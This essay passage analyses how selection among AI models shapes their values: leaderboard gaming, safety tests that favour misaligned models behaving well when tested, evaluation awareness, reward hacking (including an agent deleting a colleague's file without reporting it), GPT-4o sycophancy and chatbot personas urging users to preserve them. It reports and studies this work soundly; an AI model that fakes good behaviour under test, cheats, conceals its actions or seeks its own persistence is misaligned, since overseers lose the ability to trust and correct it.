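Training usually leaves a developer with more than one model, because the training software saves snapshots, called checkpoints, and teams try different data and settings for the final stages. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the candidates usually perform about equally well overall but excel at different tasks. Choosing the official model means compromising across many tests, and a clear lead on a popular leaderboard can tip the decision.

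Choosing which candidate to release is a further round of selection, this time among whole models. A reward in training strengthens some of a model's behaviours relative to others, whereas a release decision keeps one candidate with all its behaviours and discards the other candidates. A developer who picks the candidate with the best coding score also gets that candidate's tone and its tendency to cheat, even if nobody compared the candidates on those traits.

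### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. By 2025 the press and the AI industry were paying close attention to the ranking.

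Singh and colleagues sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 to see who was testing unreleased models. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of private variants, so a company could test many and reveal only the best. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to do this but not how it chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

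Meta said in the fine print of its release documents that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality" (quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, thevergetoday.pages.dev). The public could not download this version. The leaderboard's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, and they added the public version to the leaderboard (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

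Llama 4 is therefore an awkward example of leaderboard votes determining which model people use. Voters' preferences shaped the model Meta displayed, but may have had much less effect on the one it released. The case better shows what a developer could do by using the same method on a model it did intend to release.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose a developer has n candidates, each with a test score S and a true quality Q. Both are measured in standard deviations from the candidates' average, and they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Quality can then be split into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

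Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ε is a standard normal variable independent of S. The developer picks the candidate with the highest S. Because S carries no information about ε, the winner's ε is still zero on average, and so

average quality of the winner = ρ × (average of the highest of n scores)

The table gives the average gains for a correlation of 0.5.

| Candidates tested | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
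|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

With 27 candidates, the winner's score is about 2.0 standard deviations above average, while its quality is only about 1.0 above. The developer has found a better model, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Returns diminish quickly, so going from 27 candidates to 1,000 adds less to the score than the first 27 did. If ρ were negative, testing more candidates would make the released model worse.

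Choosing the highest-scoring model can also change traits that nobody measured, just as rewarding accuracy can make answers longer. Breeders call this a correlated response, and the same formula gives its size if ρ is the trait's correlation with the score. Suppose voters like chatty answers, and chattiness has a correlation of 0.7 with the score. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will on average be 1.4 standard deviations chattier than the typical candidate but only 1.0 standard deviations better in quality, even though the developer never compared the candidates' chattiness.

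### What the Arena disputes

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both good enough on internal tests to be final candidates. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the site's operator, replied correctly that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap. Each interval extends about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the difference between the copies has a standard error of about 15 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But Singh and colleagues used identical copies so that any gap would be due to chance, and chance alone moved one copy past four competitors. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is more than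 twice its standard error and probably partly reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

The Arena had a stronger case when it objected to a simulation in the paper. Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and elsewhere a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The gain is the figure in the table multiplied by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, so the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen this spread themselves. Its own estimate of the bias was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is consistent with a standard error of about 5 points in each score.

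It also argued that this bias fades as new visitors vote. When a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it planned to label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It denied favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

Fresh votes correct the number on the leaderboard, but they don't undo the choice of model or make voters' preferences a better measure of quality. If the chance error in the votes is unrelated to quality, the correlation ρ between a variant's measured score and its quality is the product of two other correlations. The first is between the measured score and the score the variant would get with unlimited votes, and the second is between that unlimited-vote score and quality. If these are 0.83 and 0.6, ρ is 0.5. Collecting more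 votes can raise the first correlation to 1, but ρ will never exceed 0.6.

The Arena's main defence concerns the second correlation. The Decoder reported that its operators told critics that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". In effect, they were saying that popularity with voters is the right criterion, or close to it. That may be true for many everyday questions, but popularity is a poor criterion where people can't check an answer or would rather hear something false. OpenAI's GPT-4o later became the best-known example of this problem.

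The leaderboard can also influence training directly, because each private variant gives its developer more of the visitors' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. The Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human visitors would vote. That is a fair objection, but the experiment still shows how a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving much in general.

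### A safety test as a filter

A leaderboard favors the model with the highest score, whereas a safety test usually rejects any model that scores below a minimum. Suppose a developer runs a safety test on 2,000 candidate models. Most are sound. Some are misaligned, meaning that they have goals their developers don't share, and this shows in tests. A few are misaligned but behave well when tested.

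| Kind of model | Before the test | Chance of passing | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1,500 | 95% | 1,425 |
| Visibly misaligned | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Misaligned, well behaved when tested | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,555 |

The test is worth running, because it cuts misaligned models from 25% of the candidates to about 8% of those that pass (130 out of 1,555). But the share of misaligned models that are well-behaved rises from 20% to 69%. A sound model is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a visibly misaligned one, but only 1.06 times as likely as a well-behaved misaligned one, so the developer is hardly selecting between sound models and those that merely behave well in tests.

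A developer's records of rejected models will be full of visibly misaligned ones, because those are what the safety test catches. Most of the misaligned models in use will be ones the test missed, so studying the rejects would give a misleading idea of what to look for after release.

Running the same test again helps less than running a different one. If the pass rates stay the same, a second round leaves about 1,354 sound models, 4 visibly misaligned ones and 81 misaligned ones that behave well in tests, so 5.9% of the remaining models are misaligned. A different second test, which the well-behaved misaligned models pass only half the time, would lower that to 3.5% because it catches models that the first test misses.

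So far the developer has discarded the models that fail, but models can be expensive to train, so the obvious alternative is to train the failures further until they pass. Suppose the developer retrains the 360 visibly misaligned models that failed, and this makes 80% of them sound but teaches the other 20% only to behave well in tests. After they retake the test, 10.3% of all the survivors are misaligned, compared with 8.4% when the developer discarded the failures. These proportions are invented, and retraining that worked 95% of the time would give a much better result. But training against a test does more than filter models, because it can create the ones that the test is worst at catching.

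### Models that recognise tests

A misaligned model could pass a safety test without any plan to deceive, because its bad habits don't come up in the test. A more worrying explanation is that the model recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, stated that the model recognised many of the alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some misbehaviour became more common.

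A safety test can become a much weaker filter when models recognise it. Suppose a visibly misaligned model would pass 10% of the time if it never recognised the test, but it recognises the test in 60% of attempts and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64% of the time. The developer is over six times as likely to release it, even though its aims haven't changed.

Recognising a safety test helps a sound model much less than a misaligned one, since a sound model nearly always passes anyway. Among misaligned models, testing therefore selects for those that recognise tests, even if the developers would much prefer models that don't. Any capable model might notice that a scenario is artificial, so recognition is not itself a sign of bad intentions. It matters if the model acts differently as a result, but good results on a recognised test can't show whether it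 does.

### Selection over many generations of models

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, by Jonathan Eicher, simulates such a filter over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, its true value to the world and its alignment signal, which is how good it looks in a test. A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and higher-scoring models contribute more copies to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if its value is negative but its signal is positive.

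In the simplest version, value and signal follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The formula comes from geometry. A point whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability that it falls in a given wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. When value and signal are written in terms of these coordinates, the cases with negative value and positive signal form a wedge with an angle of π/2 − arcsin(ρ). The deceptive share is therefore 25% when the test is uninformative, about 17% at a correlation of 0.5, about 10% at 0.8 and zero at 1.

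Selection then changes the share of beliefs that are harmful but have good signals. With a correlation of zero, this share rose from 25% to about 35% in the simulations, because the test removed beliefs with bad signals and half of the beliefs with good signals were harmful. The models' final scores averaged 0.39 to 0.43 at every correlation, but their average true value ranged from roughly zero when the test was uninformative to 0.40 when it was perfect. Anyone who saw only the scores could not have told a perfect test from a useless one. The best-of-n formula predicts the same pattern, with the score rising as usual and quality rising by ρ times as much.

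Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters: a benign one with high value and a good signal, a neutral one with both near zero, and a deceptive one with negative value and a signal as good as the benign cluster's. When deceptive beliefs started at 10% of the total, they ended at 32%, and when they started at 50%, they ended at 55%. Eicher calls the growth from a low starting share troubling.

However, the two percentages measure different things. The starting figure is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster. The final figure is the share of beliefs from any cluster that have negative value and a positive signal, and the neutral cluster is so close to zero that many of its beliefs qualify.

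If the other two clusters supply 45% of beliefs each, and value and signal vary independently within a cluster with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1, then between 23% and 26% of beliefs are deceptive on the final measure before selection begins. The share therefore rises from about a quarter to a third, not from a tenth to a third. In the case with a headline starting share of 50%, the same assumptions give a starting share between 40% and 56% on the final measure, so deceptive beliefs may not have increased. Selection still fails to remove deceptive beliefs in these simulations, which is a problem, but the increase is much smaller than in the headline numbers.

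Eicher simulated changes such as fine-tuning by adding random mutations, in which a model swaps some of its beliefs for new ones. The mutations made the tests easier to satisfy without making the models better. With these mutations, the average score under strong selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but moving from weak to strong selection lowered true value slightly, from −0.06 to −0.08.

Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not work on its own, and true value fell by 0.06 compared with the baseline. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to tell good beliefs from bad ones reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores, which would hurt a company that competes on them. Combining these two remedies with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.12, with scores almost unchanged. Eicher didn't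 test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Improving the evaluators amounts to raising ρ, so it is unsurprising that it helped. It is less obvious that changing the questions without understanding the models any better can backfire.

### How much variation survives release

Released models differ in how often they cheat, which suggests that developers' filters don't all remove the same faults. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without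 reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all these models had passed whatever tests their developers required. The individual figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but errors of that size can't explain the whole range. Models from the same company also differ widely, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Claude Opus 5.5.

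The tracker can't show whether training or the choice among candidates produced these differences. Research by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that training did. According to CyberScoop, the institute found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and its researchers attributed the differences to how developers train and align their models. If that is right, a developer can select against cheating without giving up capability.

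A developer who doesn't check for cheating may well select for it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited the test. Of two equally capable candidates, the one that cheats undetected will get the higher score. By the best-of-n formula, a developer who picks the highest scorer from a large batch will tend to pick one that cheats, and this tendency grows with the number of candidates.

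Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to pass. It tests models that are already available, so its results affect which models spread only if buyers or developers act on them. Rankings depend on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, while OpenAI's models did best on cheating. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which is a good reason for others to repeat the cheating test, though it isn't evidence of bias.

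### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it filters models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the required standard, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

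During research, OpenAI runs the model in isolated environments because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use the model outside those environments, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of real work done with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Employees then use the model for their own jobs, where it has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models, and staff review the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use.

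The internal stage adds a different kind of evidence to the selection. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has fewer signs of one to detect in a replayed programming job, and probably fewer still in an employee's actual work. In the invented example, a second test of a different kind cut the misaligned share of survivors to 3.5%, while repeating the first test cut it only to 5.9%. Months of ordinary use could serve as that different test, provided that monitoring detects what the model does. Such use is riskier than a test, because a misaligned model can damage real systems.

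As a second criterion, OpenAI assesses how easily a model can be monitored, both during training and before release. A model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Without this criterion, rejecting every model with incriminating reasoning could favour models that cheat just as much but write less about it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Reviewers would then decide which checkpoints get further training, well before there is a finished candidate to accept or reject.

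The people who apply the filter have unequal power. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The leadership also has to care about sales and competitors.

There is some evidence that the board committee uses its authority. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony, in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. A delay gives staff time to gather evidence and fix faults, but it affects which values reach the public only if OpenAI then changes the model or releases a different one. If OpenAI changes the model by training it further against the tests it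 failed, the reviewers need a different test to find out whether the training worked.

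## GPT-4o: user approval as training signal, launch test and reason to keep a model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and spent the next year adjusting it, partly based on which versions ChatGPT's users liked. The August 2024 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update that users "tend to prefer", according to experiments and feedback. OpenAI admitted in the same entry that it could not yet say exactly how the new answers differed from the old ones. Darwin's owner of pointers similarly bred from his best dogs without any plan for the breed.

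Researchers also trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. People inside OpenAI credited the model with large rises in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released a further update over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24, 2025. Its *ChatGPT Release Notes* called the changes to the model's manner "subtle". Many users found the new version absurdly flattering. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and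 former OpenAI employees. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mechanism. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer by several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

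OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how a useful signal might do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 1. If feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

candid: (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7w

flattering: (1 − w) × 0.6 + w × 1 = 0.6 + 0.4w

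Candid answers get a higher reward than flattering ones as long as the weight w is below about 36%. At a weight of 20%, candid answers score 0.86 and flattering ones 0.68. At 40%, the scores are 0.72 and 0.76, so training pushes the model toward flattery, although nobody has decided that flattery is good.

The same arithmetic may explain a puzzling remark in the post-mortem. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. The April changes, which also concerned memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. If two changes each raise the effective weight of user approval by 20 percentage points, candour still scores higher after either change alone but not after both, so a team that tests them one at a time will approve both.

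In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite sycophancy as evidence for their broader claim that training data do not distinguish between helping people and getting people to say they have been helped, and that current models are learning the second. OpenAI had made users' thumbs-up part of the reward in the April update, which is enough to explain the model's flattery.

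### The launch test

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

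HH did less well with the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone and tests each candidate by talking to it. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

OpenAI says that the evaluations on fixed sets of prompts and the A/B tests looked good, and that only the testers' impressions were negative. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now thinks that this was the wrong call. Neither account names the person who made the final decision, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Managers decided that the reactions of users in the A/B test should outweigh the doubts of the company's own specialists, and those users had no say in how much their reactions would count.

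OpenAI says its specialist testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

None of OpenAI's evaluations before launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do.

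The A/B test was a poor substitute for the missing evaluation because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model on those same ratings, and a model trained to win approval tends to score well on a measure of approval even if it has other flaws.

An average over all users also hides harm to a few. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so these small percentages represent very large numbers of people. But if a new version drove away every user in a group of that size and made everyone else 1% more likely to return, it would clearly pass the test.

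People who are struggling may keep using a chatbot. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people might turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use may not be the cause. Either way, a company that treats daily return visits as a sign of satisfaction will count some of its worst-off users as satisfied.

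### What OpenAI changed, and what it kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and said it might let volunteers try some versions early.

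OpenAI restored a March update known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or which version was responsible, but a preference test would not have recorded this kind of outcome.

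OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's own measurements. On a fixed set of prompts designed to draw out flattery, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145, where lower is better. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% in conversations with free users and 75% in those with paying users. These results suggest that OpenAI could train against sycophancy once it had a test for it.

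### Removal and return

On August 4, 2025, three days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. HH had done well on daily returns.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice, as Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. People protested at once. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 all paying users could select it again. Three days later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question",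 and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

Users had reasons besides flattery to want GPT-4o back. Willison quotes one commenter who relied on it for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt this work. The software that sends each question to a suitable version of GPT-5 also broke for part of launch day, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber". Newgas, in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, thinks the botched launch caused much of the trouble but that the complaints still taught OpenAI something. The company could conclude that sycophancy is frightening and best avoided, or that a model's popularity depends more on sycophancy than on quality.

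OpenAI's conduct that autumn fits both lessons. In October it updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI also added a section to the Model Spec against encouraging users to depend on the chatbot or withdraw from other people. In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The accompanying memo's goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

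### Retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that most had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Their feedback had since shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

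Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage is a weak measure of how much people liked GPT-4o, because only subscribers could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had set these restrictions itself, and then gave GPT-4o's low share as a reason for removing it.

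According to To Vima, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, but the public announcement didn't mention harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, some of them to save the model. One user, Brandon Estrella, credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide.

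This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, though businesses could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 3, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* stated that developers could still use it through the API. The protests of August 2025 had therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months. Complaints kept ChatGPT's older Standard Voice available for longer. OpenAI had planned to retire it in September 2025, but the November 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* gives December 11, 2026 as its last day.

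### Personas that users copy

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's parameters, so users could not copy the model itself, but they could copy the characters, or personas, it played. Adele Lopez argues in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) that some of these personas spread because they lead people to preserve and repost them.

Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a recurring pattern. A user reports that a chatbot has "awakened" and begins posting long statements on its behalf, often about consciousness, recursion and spirals, so Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. Many of the users then take up projects that help such personas to persist:

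- They share "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.
- They save "spores", files that describe one particular persona in enough detail to revive it later or on another company's model.
- They publish manifestos, many with the stated aim of getting into the training data of future models.
- They campaign for AI rights, including the right to continue existing.

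On this account, the variants are personas, people do the copying, and a persona that asks to be shared has an advantage over one that doesn't. No persona needs to intend this. Lopez compares the relationship to symbiosis and reserves the word "parasite" for cases where the user is harmed, mostly by false beliefs that the persona reinforces.

Some evidence suggests that the copying works. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the expected kind. A reader who had been through such an episode reported reviving one persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. The timing also points to GPT-4o. Lopez found almost no cases that fit the pattern before January 2025, a sudden increase at the start of April, and a decline after OpenAI withdrew the model in August. The April 25 update came too late to have started the increase, and Lopez suspects the March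 27 update, the version OpenAI returned to after the rollback. But OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on April 10, and dates alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The evidence on numbers is much weaker. Lopez had recorded 115 cases when readers asked about scale, and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez had only an impression that the phenomenon was still growing, but more slowly than before August. The search also found people through their public posts, and public posting is the behaviour the theory sets out to explain. The sample would therefore include few personas that encouraged secrecy, and few of the many users who met a similar persona and closed the window.

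It is hard to tell whether personas were copied or arose independently without knowing their rate of spread. Suppose 100 personas arise spontaneously and each persona, original or copied, leads on average to R new ones. If R is below 1, the eventual total is 100/(1 − R). An R of 0.8 gives 500 personas, 400 of them copies. The total would also be 500 if every persona had arisen spontaneously. If R is above 1, copying alone would sustain growth. We can't tell from Lopez's cases which of these is closest to the truth.

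Repeated invention is a serious possibility, because similar models may drift towards similar themes. Anthropic had reported that its Claude 4 models tended towards a state of "spiritual bliss", which Lopez regards as the same phenomenon. One reader pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4's training text probably ended in January 2025, before the Reddit wave, so the model likely arrived at these themes independently. If so, two personas that both talk about spirals need not have a common ancestor.

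One reader complained that the post says too little about what users believe or want, so it can't be used to predict which personas people will pass on. Another thought the impulse comes from people, whose ideas the chatbot amplifies, rather than from the chatbot, as the parasite theory holds. A third challenged the claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic and asked for data. The post now says only that most cases seem parasitic to Lopez.

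I think the objection about users' wishes is the most useful because it suggests how to test the theory. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, also notes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what it predicts. If selection among personas matters, seeds that include a request to repost them should become more common than equally old seeds that don't. Researchers could check this by tracing copied passages and the changes people make to them. So far, Lopez has shown that people copy personas, but not that the personas most likely to be copied are displacing the others.

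Lopez extends the argument to GPT-4o and doubts that its return in August was just luck. Some personas may well have encouraged their users to protest. But people who had lost a writing partner or a confidant had their own reasons to complain, and nobody has counted how many protesters a persona had encouraged.

### Who selected GPT-4o

The case can be read as ordinary product design with a bad metric. OpenAI chose the reward signals, ran the tests, withdrew the April update within days and built the sycophancy evaluation it had lacked. Unlike natural selection, it was able to recognize that it had been rewarding the wrong trait. GPT-5 was less flattering, and in 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o despite the petitions. Users could never have kept the model in ChatGPT against the company's wishes.

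OpenAI made the final decisions, but it seems to have based them on user approval. It has said that it went ahead with the April launch because users liked the model, so it would almost certainly have decided differently if they had reacted differently. The same seems true of the model's return in August, which reversed a decision the company had made the day before. User approval had already been part of the training reward, so it was a criterion at three stages, and at two of them OpenAI followed it over a judgement its own staff had made.

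Even the rollback in April was partly a response to users, who complained loudly about a model that testers had preferred. The results may have differed because people can enjoy a compliment in a single answer and still dislike a chatbot that pays compliments all day. OpenAI went against users' wishes most clearly when it removed the model in August and when it retired it in February. After the August removal, Plus subscribers had reason to hope for the model's return after one day and got it back after five. The February retirement came after lawsuits and press reports had made the harm public.

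I find the second reading more convincing for spring to autumn 2025. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic before most of the lawsuits, so it did not wait for every harm to become visible before acting. It still uses approval as a criterion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the software that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions learned continuously from which answers users preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness. The April update lasted only a few days because its flattery was blatant enough for people to mock, while the less blatant March version stayed in place until August.

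## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a buyer against a developer's restrictions

ChatGPT's users influenced OpenAI through millions of separate ratings and visits, but they could not negotiate with the company the way a large customer can. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the department used its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. The dispute helps show whether a powerful buyer can change the values of AI systems by choosing whom to buy from.

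### From a contract to a ban

The fullest account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

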